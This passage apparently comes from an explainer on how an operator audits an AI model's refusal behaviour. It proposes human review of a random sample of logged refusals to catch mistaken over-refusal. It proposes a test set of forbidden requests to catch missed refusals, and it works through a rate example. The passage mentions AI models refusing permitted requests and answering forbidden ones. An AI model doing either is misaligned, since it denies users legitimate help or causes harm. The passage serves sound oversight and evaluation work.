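It can do this by having people review a random sample of refusals from its logs, with protection for users' privacy. A few hundred would be enough to show whether most refusals are mistaken. Reading a random sample of answers works much less well for finding violations. In the example, the model answers 50 forbidden requests in a million, so 10,000 random conversations would contain 0.5 violations on average. To measure missed refusals, the operator needs a test consisting of forbidden requests.
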